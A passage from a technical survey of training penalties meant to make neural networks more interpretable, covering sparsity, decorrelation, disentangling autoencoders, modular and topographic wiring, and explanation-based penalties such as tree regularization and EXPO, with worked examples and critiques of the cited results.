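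Normalization can help or hurt, depending on where it is applied. A LayerNorm directly after the penalized activations cancels any uniform shrinkage, so the network can lower the penalty by scaling down all the activations, without increasing any weights to compensate. Normalizing before measuring the penalty prevents this. For example, the L1 sum divided by the activation vector's Euclidean length is 1.34 for both (4, 2) and (0.4, 0.2), and 1 for (6, 0), so it falls only when the activations' relative sizes change. Sparse autoencoders often hold each direction's output weights at length 1, so the weights can't grow to offset smaller activations.

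Even real sparsity can be counterproductive. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding by Lecomte and colleagues that sparse regularization can cause polysemantic neurons. If a neuron's random starting weights favour two unrelated features, a penalty on activity does not cause a second neuron to take over one of them.

### Monosemantic neurons at no cost in toy models

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger compared L1 with a method that adds no activity penalty. They generated 512 features, each present with probability 1/64, and compressed them into 64 numbers with a fixed random matrix. A network with 1,024 ReLU neurons had to recover all 512. They knew the true features, so they could present each one alone and divide a neuron's largest response by the sum of its responses. They called a neuron monosemantic if this ratio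 exceeded 0.999.

Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate in one comparison, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features. The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, so weak interference from other features probably did not activate them.

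Jermyn and colleagues therefore started the biases around −1. No neuron fires at that setting, so to keep training from stalling, they let weight decay shrink the biases until neurons began to fire, then turned it off for the second half of training. This produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate they tried, with task loss and monosemanticity comparable to the best L1 run. With L1, they had to find a coefficient large enough to remove polysemantic neurons but small enough not to raise the task loss.

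In these networks, greater monosemanticity did not reduce performance, and the initialization and learning rate determined which of several equally good solutions training found. But the networks had twice as many neurons as features. With 256 to 512 neurons, the more monosemantic networks performed slightly worse. When the average input contained about twice as many features as it had dimensions, almost no monosemantic neurons remained. Even the most monosemantic networks kept 65 polysemantic neurons, one more than the number of input dimensions. Together, these neurons made a linear adjustment to the output. If language models have far more features than neurons, as the superposition hypothesis implies, it may not be possible to make them more monosemantic without reducing performance.

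### Decorrelating neurons

If two neurons always rise and fall together, neither has a separate meaning. A decorrelation penalty adds up the squared covariances between different neurons in a layer:

$$\Omega_{\text{dec}}=\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij}^2,\qquad C_{ij}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_b (a_{ib}-\bar a_i)(a_{jb}-\bar a_j)$$

where $\bar a_i$ is neuron $i$'s average activation. The gradient for one activation is

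$$\frac{\partial\Omega_{\text{dec}}}{\partial a_{ib}}=\frac{4}{B}\sum_{j\neq i}C_{ij}\,(a_{jb}-\bar a_j)$$

Suppose neurons $i$ and $j$ usually rise together. The penalty pushes $i$ down on inputs where $j$ is above its average and up on inputs where $j$ is below it. The push weakens as the covariance shrinks.

A layer of 16,384 neurons has about 134 million pairs, and hisku notes that the computation required usually limits such penalties to selected layers. Networks can also lower the penalty by rescaling activations, even more easily than with L1, because dividing all activations by ten divides the penalty by 10,000. Using correlations prevents this because they divide out each neuron's spread.

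Uncorrelated neurons can still be polysemantic. If two independent features have equal variance and each has its own neuron, rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features but leaves the covariance at zero. If the variances are 4 and 1, the same rotation gives a covariance of 1.5, so the penalty favours the original neurons, but only because their variances differ. Some versions also push every variance towards 1, which removes this difference.

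An orthogonality penalty applies the same idea to directions, for example by summing $(w_i\cdot w_j)^2$ over all pairs of feature directions. Its gradient pushes each direction away from the others in proportion to their overlap. *Identifying Intervenable and Interpretable Features via Orthogonality Regularization* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) built on a method that fine-tunes language models around a sparse autoencoder, and made the autoencoder's decoder directions almost orthogonal. Interference between features fell, while performance on the target data stayed essentially the same. Written explanations of different features also became more distinct as the penalty grew stricter.

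Miller and colleagues also argue that their penalty makes the decomposition unique, which would address the criticism that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model often find different features. However, the directions in a dictionary cannot all be exactly orthogonal when there are more directions than dimensions. In *Training for Interpretability*, hisku compares an orthogonality penalty with L1 and TopK in a small language-model experiment.

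### Independence in autoencoders

Two units can be uncorrelated but still dependent. If one unit outputs $x$, spread evenly around zero, and another outputs $x^2$, their correlation is zero even though the first determines the second. Disentangling autoencoders are trained to make their units fully independent, in the hope that each unit will capture one factor of variation, such as an object's size.

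Most of them modify the variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder turns an image into a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each unit of a short code. The VAE draws a random value for each unit from that distribution, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the values. The β-VAE minimizes

$$\text{reconstruction loss}+\beta\sum_j\tfrac12\bigl(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-\ln\sigma_j^2-1\bigr)$$

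averaged over the data, and $\beta=1$ gives the ordinary VAE. The second term's gradient pulls each mean towards 0 and each standard deviation towards 1. A unit that reaches those values on every image is pure noise, so a unit stays informative only if it improves reconstruction enough to pay for itself. The term is cheap to compute and resists rescaling, because the noise has to shrink along with the signal. A unit with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 costs 2.32, and dividing both by ten raises the cost to 2.52.

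On average, this term equals the information that the code carries about the image plus the mismatch between the overall distribution of codes and a set of independent Gaussians. Raising $\beta$ therefore penalizes useful information as well as dependence. Two later methods, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, add a penalty on dependence alone, called the total correlation:

$$\mathrm{TC}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Bigl(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Bigr)$$

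Here $q(z)$ is the distribution of whole codes across the data set, and the product is what that distribution would be if the units were independent. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much the two differ. For two Gaussian units with correlation $\rho$, the total correlation is $-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$, or 0.14 at $\rho=0.5$ and 0.83 at $\rho=0.9$. Minimizing it pushes $\rho$ towards zero, and the gradient is larger when the units are more strongly correlated.

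Estimating the total correlation directly would require a pass through the whole training set. FactorVAE instead trains a second network to distinguish real codes from codes whose units come from different images, and β-TCVAE uses a biased estimate from each batch. DIP-VAE only pushes the covariance matrix of the code towards the identity.

### Why independence cannot identify the meaningful factors

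Suppose two independent standard Gaussian factors, size $s$ and brightness $b$, generate a set of images. Define two new variables by rotating them:

$$u=\frac{s+b}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{s-b}{\sqrt2}$$

Both $u$ and $v$ have variance 1, and their covariance is $(1-1)/2=0$. Because they are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance makes them independent. A decoder can recover $s$ and $b$ from $u$ and $v$, so it can produce the same images with the same frequencies. A code made of $u$ and $v$ therefore satisfies an independence penalty just as well as a code made of size and brightness, even though changing either $u$ or $v$ changes both properties.

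A theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) extends this to any set of independent factors with a probability density. The proof converts each factor to a Gaussian, rotates the Gaussians so that every new variable depends on every old one, and converts the results back. Infinitely many rotations meet this condition. A method trained only on the images can't determine which set of variables is the meaningful one, even with unlimited data.

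The theorem does not rule out methods that assume more than independence. For example, Comon showed in 1994 that independence does identify the factors if they combine linearly and are not Gaussian. The proof's conversion steps are nonlinear, so allowing only linear combinations excludes the counterexamples. An architecture can therefore supply information that an independence penalty lacks, but only if its assumptions fit the data.

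To see how much this matters in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, combining six methods, six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds and seven image data sets with known factors. They scored the models on six measures of disentanglement. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Models with a good seed and a poor penalty strength often scored higher than models with a poor seed and a good penalty strength.

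They found no reliable way to recognize the good models without labels. When they chose settings on one data set and applied them to another, the resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one only 59.3% of the time. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) recommends studying settings with a few labels or some weaker supervision.

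The penalties reduced dependence in the randomly drawn codes. But researchers usually treat the means as the representation, and the total correlation of the means generally rose as the penalty grew stronger. The exception was the version of DIP-VAE that penalizes the covariance of the means directly. Representations with higher disentanglement scores also did not reliably help later classifiers learn from fewer examples. This may be partly because the scores differ systematically from one another, as *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) reports. The data sets were mostly synthetic, and the study did not test whether people could understand the codes.

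### Training for and against class-selective neurons

An image classifier's neurons often respond more to one class than to others, and many researchers use this to explain what the neurons do. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether classifiers need such neurons. Their penalty requires class labels, unlike the others described here. It uses a selectivity index for each unit:

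$$SI=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for the others. Averages of 3 and 1 give an index of 0.5, and dividing both by ten changes nothing. They subtracted $\alpha$ times the average index from the loss, so a positive $\alpha$ encouraged selectivity and a negative one discouraged it.

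Discouraging selectivity in ResNet18, an 18-layer classifier, cut its selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised its accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, from 51.6% to 53.6%. A smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, another image benchmark, lost no accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy even at the lowest strength tested, and at high strength ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%.

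Discouraging class selectivity in single neurons might only have moved it into linear combinations of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combinations with the highest selectivity and found that selectivity had fallen there too. But class selectivity captures only one way a neuron can be interpretable. A neuron that responds only to fur is monosemantic, yet its selectivity index may be low because many classes of animal have fur. Rewarding class selectivity throughout the network discourages shared features like this one, so the resulting loss of accuracy is weak evidence about the effect of monosemantic neurons in general.

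### Does monosemanticity help or harm language models?

Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, proposed that large models perform well partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. Switching off neurons that responded to French harmed a 70-million-parameter model more than a 6.9-billion-parameter one. They scored each activation by its squared distance from the neuron's average, divided by the neuron's variance, and tried to suppress the highest-scoring ones during training.

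Wang and colleagues change the signal instead of adding a penalty. Suppose a neuron's average output is 1, but it outputs 7 for cats. Their method passes 1 to the later layers in place of the 7, so those layers have to rely on other neurons. An ordinary gradient would favour raising the 1 towards 7, and applying it would push the hidden 7 up to, say, 8. The method reverses the gradient's sign, which lowers the 7 instead.

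On a set of language tests, the average score of BERT, an early language model, rose from 79.6 to 80.2, and to 80.5 after tuning. The largest image classifier stayed at 85.1% accuracy and reached 85.2% after tuning. The experiments did not include large language models. The monosemanticity score also measures how rare and extreme an activation is, so a neuron that occasionally spikes for both French and car wheels would count as monosemantic.

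Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, disputed the link with size. By a measure based on weights and biases, Pythia-410M was more monosemantic than Pythia-6.9B, but Pythia-1B was less monosemantic than Pythia-1.4B. They then studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of better and worse answers. DPO increased their measures of monosemanticity in most layers, so they added a penalty to increase them further:

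$$\lVert zz^{\top}-I\rVert_F^2$$

The rows of $z$ are normalized activation vectors for different inputs, and the penalty adds up the squared differences between $zz^{\top}$ and the identity matrix. On a toxicity test, GPT-3.5 judged the following percentages of answers acceptable:

| Model | DPO | L1 penalty | Decorrelation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B base | 44 | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 30 | 28 | 43 |
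| Llama 3 8B instruct | 56 | 58 | 57 |

The decorrelation penalty also did best on the two other tests, for all three models. The results depended heavily on which layer was penalized, and the gains were smaller for Llama 3.

These gains probably did not come from monosemantic neurons. The entries of $zz^{\top}$ compare the model's responses to different inputs, not the behaviour of different neurons. Rotating all the activation vectors together leaves every entry unchanged, so the penalty does not favour one feature per neuron over a mixture of features in every neuron. Yan and colleagues suggest that the penalty reduces overfitting by encouraging more varied features, which could help whether or not individual neurons become easier to interpret. The method of Wang and colleagues could help by making a network less dependent on any one neuron. Both methods could therefore improve performance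 even though one was designed to suppress monosemanticity and the other to encourage it.

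## Penalties on connections and their layout

Some penalties act on the weights, which determine how neurons are connected, rather than on which neurons fire. Researchers use them to encourage few, short or neatly grouped connections, hoping that people will be able to read the network like a wiring diagram by following the lines from input to output.

Ordinary training does not favor a tidy layout of neurons. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes neither the function the network computes nor its L1 and L2 penalties, so the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. In a brain, position matters because long connections use more energy, take up more space and delay signals. Liu, Gan and Tegmark used this idea to design Brain-Inspired Modular Training (BIMT) in *Seeing is Believing* (2023).

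### Brain-Inspired Modular Training

BIMT first gives every neuron a position. The neurons of a layer sit at equal intervals along a line of width $A$, and neighbouring layers are a distance $y_*$ apart. The length $d$ of a connection is the sideways distance between its two neurons plus $y_*$. The loss is

$$\ell=\ell_{\text{pred}}+\lambda\Bigl(\sum_{\text{connections}} d\,|w|+y_*\sum_{\text{biases}}|b|\Bigr)$$

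where $\ell_{\text{pred}}$ is the task loss. If $A$ is zero, all connections are equally long and the penalty is ordinary L1. For most of their small experiments on formulas, Liu and colleagues used $A=2$ and $y_*=0.1$. A connection straight to the next layer then has length 0.1, and one that crosses the full width has length 2.1, so the same weight costs 21 times as much. With the one-weight task loss $(w-3)^2/2$ and $\lambda=1$, the short connection would settle at a weight of 2.9 and the long one at 0.9.

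Gradient descent can shrink a long connection, but it is bad at moving a neuron to a better place. An idle neuron in the better place has weights near zero. Its contribution to the output is a product of two small weights, while its penalty grows in direct proportion to each, so the first small increases in those weights add more to the penalty than they remove from the task loss. BIMT therefore also swaps neurons. Every 200 training steps, it ranks the neurons in each layer by the total size of their weights. For each of the top few, it makes the swap within the layer that reduces the penalty most, if any does.

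Suppose a neuron on the far left is connected to an input and an output, both on the far right, by weights of 2. The penalty on its connections is $2\times2.1+2\times2.1=8.4$. Swapping it with an idle neuron on the right reduces the penalty to 0.4 and leaves the network's output unchanged. *Growing Brains* (2023), which applies BIMT to recurrent networks, adds that without swaps, a network that starts out performing well would mostly keep its long connections.

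In one experiment, a network had to compute two formulas from four inputs:

$$y_1=x_2^2+\sin(\pi x_4),\qquad y_2=(x_1+x_3)^3$$

A drawing of the network after training with BIMT showed two separate modules, one connecting $x_2$ and $x_4$ to the first output and the other connecting $x_1$ and $x_3$ to the second. The loss did not specify which inputs belonged together. In the drawing, each line's thickness is proportional to the connection's weight, so very weak connections between the modules could be present but invisible.

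The test loss on this task rose from 0.0058 to 0.0074. On two other sets of formulas, it rose roughly eightfold and elevenfold, but to no more than 0.0013. Accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, fell from 98.5% to 98.0%.

A clear diagram of a network doesn't always show how the network computes its answer. Liu and colleagues also used BIMT to train a network to add two numbers modulo 59, which means finding the remainder when their sum is divided by 59. The trained network had three parallel modules, and removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. This sharp drop suggests that each module supplies information the others lack. Liu and colleagues compare the modules to voters in a majority vote, but if three voters were reliable, any two of them should still get the answer right.

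The diagrams also depend on chance. Adding noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the starting weights noticeably changed the final wiring, but not its overall tree shape. Sparse wiring did not always give individual neurons a clear meaning. In a small transformer that had to infer a slope from an example, pairs of neurons encoded the slope jointly, and no single neuron determined it.

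All these networks were small enough to train on a laptop processor within two hours, and Liu and colleagues say it is unclear whether BIMT works at larger scales. Looking for modules by eye would not work in larger networks. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends length penalties to reinforcement learning and adds methods for extracting the modules and identifying what they do.

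### Pushing weights into blocks

BIMT lets modules emerge wherever short wiring favours them. A modularity loss instead penalizes connections between groups of neurons directly. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) describes early methods of this kind, which made MLPs easier to divide into clusters with little loss of accuracy. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, split the neurons on each side of a weight matrix into $k$ equal blocks. Their measure of clusterability is the share of squared weight that stays within matching blocks:

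$$C=\frac{\sum_{\text{same block}}W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{\text{all}}W_{ij}^2}$$

Training subtracts $\lambda C$ from the loss, where $C$ is the share of the total squared weight that lies within blocks. For example, if two neurons feed two others with weights of 3 within blocks and 1 between blocks, $C$ is 18/20, or 0.9. Halving the weights between blocks raises it to 0.97, but halving all the weights changes nothing, so the network can't improve its score by rescaling them all. Squaring also stops positive and negative weights from cancelling. The earlier paper *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024) gives a formula that adds up signed weights, so connections of 5 and −5 between blocks would count as no connection.

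With $k$ randomly chosen blocks, clusterability is about $1/k$. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, a clustering algorithm that searched for good groups reached only about 0.6 with two blocks, where chance is 0.5. In the 2024 experiments, which used four blocks, the added loss raised clusterability to 0.99 with similar accuracy.

Golechha and colleagues tested whether this made the network easier to analyse by pruning every connection that did not help it recognize a given label, then counting the parameters in the circuit that remained. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's circuits had 61% more parameters on average than the clustered network's. The difference ranged from 33% to 90% depending on the label, and from 8% to 68% on MNIST.

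The penalty might have made circuits smaller just by removing weights. Golechha and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that this is unlikely, because by their count only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters, about 0.4%, connect different blocks. But the circuits in the 2024 results contained at most about 1% of the parameters, so losing those connections could explain much of the difference in circuit size.

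The 2024 paper also claimed that the blocks specialized in different labels, with one block necessary and nearly sufficient for recognizing trucks. The 2025 paper compared clustered networks with ordinary ones divided into blocks in the same way, and found just as much specialization in the ordinary ones. Golechha and colleagues withdrew the 2024 paper in July 2025, saying that they had misinterpreted some results and that the techniques did not scale well.

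Results for language models were hardly more encouraging. When Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma, a small language model, on chemistry questions, its blocks hardly specialized by topic, and the modular version performed worse than the ordinary one. The blocks of the modular GPT-2 divided the work to some extent. Usually only one or two of the four could predict a given token alone, whereas three or four often could in the ordinary version. But single blocks of the modular version failed on 80% of the samples, which made it much harder to study a block in isolation.

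A modularity loss restricts the connections between blocks but does not determine what each block should do. Golechha and colleagues chose their blocks arbitrarily, and they suggest that their measure may work at the wrong level of detail. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) offers some support for that idea, reporting a search for separate syntax and semantics modules in Pythia 410M, an ordinary language model. On a retrieval test of the syntax module, groups of single neurons scored 0.33. Groups of directions found by rotating the activations scored 0.85, and allowing any invertible linear change of axes raised the score to 0.94. If modules mostly lie along such directions, forcing neurons into blocks may split a module across several blocks.

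Weight penalties do better when the task splits into parts, as in the BIMT formulas. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that adding a certain kind of noise, or an equivalent penalty, leads networks to find modular solutions to modular problems. It is less clear whether predicting text can be divided into parts in this way.

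### Topographic penalties

In the brain, neighbouring neurons tend to have similar functions. Topographic penalties encourage the same arrangement in a network by placing a layer's neurons on a grid and making neighbours' weights more alike. In *TopoNets*, Deb, Deb and Murty (2025) blur the grid of weights and penalize low cosine similarity between the original and the blurred version. They wanted models that resemble the brain more closely without losing much performance. In language models with about 125 million parameters, scores on a grammar test matched or came close to those of ordinary models, but an image classifier lost a quarter of its accuracy at the strongest penalty setting. *Topoformer* (2025) builds spatial order into the architecture of a language model by using local connectivity.

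Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, tested whether spatial order makes a network easier to interpret. They use the name TopoLoss, as Deb and colleagues do, but for a different formula:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\alpha\sum_{\text{neighbours }i,j}\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert^2$$

A network could reduce this penalty by shrinking all its weights, which would not change a cosine similarity. That does not seem to have happened, since the typical size of the penalized weights grew by 27% at the highest $\alpha$.

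They trained ViT-S/16, a 12-block vision transformer, on 100 classes of photographs, with three random seeds for each of three penalty strengths. They hypothesized that single neurons would become more monosemantic, and scored each neuron from 0 (equal responses to every class) to 1 (responses to only one class). They also hypothesized that superposition would decrease, so that a sparse autoencoder would need fewer active features to describe the activations.

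The third hypothesis concerned circuits. For each of 20 classes, they found the 16 neurons most active for that class. They copied those neurons' activations from an image of the class into the network's processing of a different image, and measured how much the output for the class changed. They divided this effect by the effect of copying the activations of 16 random neurons. The distance column in the table gives the average distance between the 16 neurons on the grid.

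| α | Accuracy | Monosemanticity | Active SAE features | Causal ratio | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.2% | 0.234 | 1,274 | 1.68 | 10.60 |
| 0.1 | 61.4% | 0.235 | 1,306 | 2.27 | 10.53 |
| 1 | 59.6% | 0.236 | 1,134 | 2.79 | 9.95 |

Monosemanticity did not change significantly, but the most active neurons for a class came to have much more influence on the output than random neurons. So a network's circuits can become more concentrated even if its individual neurons are no easier to interpret. This is unsurprising given the formula, because two neighbours that both respond to cats and cars satisfy the penalty just as well as two that respond only to cats. The monosemanticity score may also have missed some changes because, like the selectivity index of Leavitt and Morcos, it measures only how a neuron responds to whole classes.

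The circuit result is weaker as evidence that spatial clusters matter. Ranka and colleagues chose the 16 neurons by activity, not position, and at the highest $\alpha$ these were only 6% closer together than in the untreated network. At $\alpha=0.1$ they were not significantly closer, yet about half of the eventual increase in the causal ratio had already occurred. The result is highly significant if all 60 combinations of class and seed count as independent, but not significant if only the three seeds do ($p=0.08$). In a smaller transformer, the ratio reached only 1.42, at $\alpha=0.1$, and fell to 1.12 at $\alpha=1$.

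The SAE results are harder to interpret. Ranka and colleagues describe a TopK autoencoder that keeps 32 of its 2,048 features active, which cannot produce averages above 1,000. An autoencoder that uses more than half its features on every input is not usefully sparse. They also acknowledge that the drop at $\alpha=1$ could partly reflect the lower accuracy. Accuracy alone predicts much of the variation in active features across their nine models.

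### Signals that travel over several steps

A small set of connections may still be hard to interpret if signals pass through many of them one after another. This happens especially in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and feed their hidden neurons' activations back into those neurons at the next step. Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026), in *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*, argue that L1 is the wrong penalty for such networks because it acts on single weights, while the computation depends on whole routes through the network.

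An L1 penalty on weights does not measure an input's total influence on an output. Suppose the input reaches the output through two hidden neurons, and all four weights are 1. Ignoring nonlinearities, the total influence is $1\times1+1\times1=2$. If one of the outgoing weights is −1 instead, the two routes cancel and the influence is zero, but the L1 penalty is 4 in both cases. The penalty also does not measure how long a signal lasts. A neuron that feeds back into itself with a weight of 0.9 adds only 0.9 to the penalty, but still holds 35% of a signal after ten steps.

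Sharma and colleagues put all the weights among input, hidden and output neurons into one matrix, $W$. Each entry of $W^k$ multiplies the weights along every $k$-step route between two neurons and adds up the results. Their penalty combines routes of up to ten steps:

$$R=\sum_{k=1}^{10}(\alpha W)^k,\qquad \Omega=\sum_{\text{inputs }i,\ \text{outputs }o}|R_{io}|$$

With $\alpha=0.8$, longer routes count for less. The paper calls a network trained with this penalty an R-RNN, after the resolvent, the standard name for the version of $R$ that sums over routes of every length.

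They first checked whether a similar sum describes what an ordinary recurrent network has learned. In one task, a network received 16 noisy inputs in four groups over five time steps and had to estimate each group's mean. The sum over routes had a correlation of 0.99 with the best possible map from inputs to outputs, while the hidden-to-hidden weights had a correlation of only 0.24. Three other tasks gave similar gaps. The comparison is somewhat biased against the weights, because reordering the hidden neurons rearranges the weights without changing the sum over routes or what the network computes. The weights therefore need not resemble an input-output map even if the neurons form perfect modules.

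On the two tasks where Sharma and colleagues compared the penalties, the best R-RNN had a lower test error than the best network trained with L1. Strengthening the L1 penalty quickly damaged performance, while the R-RNNs lost little. The R-RNNs had larger weights than the L1 networks but much less total influence along routes.

These results are better evidence that the new penalty works for training than that it makes the network easier for people to read. Two strong routes that cancel add nothing to the penalty, but someone tracing the wiring would still have to work out that they cancel. In the second task, every other time step carried a signal and the rest were noise. The R-RNN mainly reduced influence along the signal routes and left the noise routes largely unchanged, so it would not help someone see which routes matter. The tasks were also small and modular by design. To apply the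 penalty to a transformer, researchers would first have to decide what counts as a neuron and a connection in a network where attention changes the routes with every input.

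## Penalties that score an explanation or place a concept

A network can score low on penalties on its activity and wiring without anyone being able to explain it. Some researchers instead fit a simple model to the network during training, as an explanation of it, and add a penalty to the loss if the simple model has to be long or fits badly. Others pick a single concept, decide in advance where in the network it should be represented, and penalize the network for representing it elsewhere.

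### Networks that a short decision tree can imitate

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input, such as whether a patient's breathing rate is above 25, and then gives an answer. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, wanted networks whose predictions a doctor could work through by hand in a reasonable time. People can do this with a small tree, but not with a network of even a few dozen neurons. Their method, tree regularization, trains the network so that a small tree can imitate it. The penalty is

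$$\Omega(W)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathrm{PathLength}(T_W,x_n)$$

where $W$ is the network's full set of weights and $T_W$ is a tree fitted to the network's own predictions, not to the correct answers. The path length is the number of questions the tree asks about input $x_n$. If a tree settles 80% of patients with one question and needs five for the rest, the penalty is $0.8\times1+0.2\times5=1.8$. Wu and colleagues preferred this average to the tree's total size, which would count a long branch in full even if few patients ever reached it.

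The penalty has no useful gradient. A small change in one weight usually leaves the tree as it was, and occasionally changes it abruptly. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second, smaller network, $\hat\Omega$, to estimate the path length directly from the first network's weights:

$$\min_{\xi}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\bigl(\Omega(W_j)-\hat\Omega(W_j,\xi)\bigr)^2+\epsilon\lVert\xi\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\xi$ denotes the surrogate network's weights. Each $W_j$ is a complete set of weights for the main network, and $\Omega(W_j)$ is the true path length of a tree fitted to it. The surrogate is differentiable, so its gradient can replace the one that the true path length lacks. Its estimates become less accurate as the main network changes, so Wu and colleagues kept refitting it to recent weights. Early in training there were too few examples to fit it to, so they added random weights and weights from unpenalized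 runs.

On a speech task, a pass through the data that included refitting the surrogate took 3,977 seconds, compared with 2,116 for a network with an L2 penalty. Refitting only once every 25 passes brought the average down to 2,191 seconds, about 4% more than L2. Size is a harder problem, because the surrogate takes every weight of the main network as an input. This was feasible for recurrent networks with up to a few hundred neurons but would not be for a language model with billions of weights.

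The medical tests used records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis and 53,236 people with HIV. Wu and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On the sepsis data, at average path lengths between 2 and 10, tree regularization gave an AUC 0.05 to 0.1 higher than L1 or L2. Trees trained directly on the data were noticeably less accurate than the tree-regularized networks.

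Doctors could judge whether the trees made clinical sense. A sepsis specialist found it sensible that the tree predicting mechanical ventilation relied on measures of breathing. The tree predicting death in hospital was stranger because it gave some young patients with no organ failure a high risk and some with organ failure a low one. This led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data.

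### What the tree leaves unexplained

The trees agreed with their networks on about 85 to 90% of test cases, though agreement was as low as 81% for death in hospital and as high as 93% for some other outcomes. A doctor who runs both can see when the tree fails to match the network, but then has no other explanation of the network's prediction.

High agreement can also be easy to achieve. If a network predicts death for one patient in ten, a tree with no splits that always predicts survival will agree with it 90% of the time. If the network is more accurate than its tree, the difference comes from the cases where they disagree, so the tree can't explain why the network is better. If the tree is just as accurate, there is little reason not to use it instead of the network.

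Even where the tree's outputs match the network's, the network may compute them differently. The tree describes how outputs depend on inputs, and the penalty has no term for the neurons in between. Tree regularization therefore simplifies a network's behaviour without necessarily making its internals readable.

Wu and colleagues also tried giving the tree less to explain by combining a hidden Markov model, which sorts each hour of a patient's stay into one of a few states, with a tree-regularized network that improves the Markov model's predictions. For ventilation, the combination reached an AUC of 0.88 with an average path length of 28, whereas the network alone needed 60. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) uses a separate tree for each region of the data, such as surgical and non-surgical patients, when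 no single small tree fits well. Somebody has to choose the regions, so this works best in fields like medicine, where experts already have good ways to divide up cases.

### Networks that a straight line can describe locally

EXPO, short for "explanation-based optimization", sets a weaker requirement than a tree that covers every input. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, started from post-hoc tools such as LIME, which explain one prediction by fitting a linear function to the model's outputs on similar inputs. If the model predicts the price of a house, the explanation lists how much that price should change for a one-unit increase in each feature. The explanation can be badly wrong if the model's output curves sharply for similar houses.

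For each training input $x$, EXPO samples $m$ nearby points $x'_1,\dots,x'_m$, finds the linear function $g_x$ that best fits the network's predictions there, and penalizes the remaining error:

$$R(f,x)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(f(x'_j)-g_x(x'_j)\bigr)^2$$

Training minimizes the task loss plus $\gamma$ times the average of $R$. The best linear fit has an exact formula, so gradients can pass through it and EXPO needs no surrogate.

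Suppose a network computes $x^2$, and the sampled points are −1, 0 and 1. Its predictions are 1, 0 and 1, the best line is flat at 2/3, and the penalty is 0.22. For a network that computes $10x$, the penalty is zero, although its output changes much faster. So EXPO does not simply favour smooth or slowly changing functions. The task loss fixes what the outputs should be, so a network also can't lower the penalty by shrinking them, as it could with some penalties on activations.

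If there are no more samples than features, a linear function can fit every sample perfectly and the penalty is zero. EXPO therefore takes a lot of computation for inputs with many features. Plumb and colleagues also tested a version that takes less computation by varying one randomly chosen feature at a time, but it helped less on average.

The table compares ordinary networks with EXPO networks on five of the paper's data sets. MAPLE, another explanation tool, learns from the data which inputs count as similar. Both explanation columns give the squared error of the linear explanation near test inputs.

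| Data set | Test error | LIME's error | MAPLE's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy | 0.14 → 0.13 | 0.041 → 0.011 | 0.018 → 0.0015 |
| Housing | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.140 → 0.057 | 0.066 → 0.033 |
| Music | 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.112 → 0.066 | 0.18 → 0.14 |
| Communities | 0.49 → 0.46 | 0.110 → 0.079 | 0.31 → 0.24 |
| Red wine | 0.65 → 0.64 | 0.033 → 0.0025 | 0.013 → 0.0028 |

The explanations became more accurate, and the predictions barely worsened. The explanations could also become shorter. For one house, the ordinary network's explanation gave a nonzero effect to all 11 features, while the EXPO network's did so for seven.

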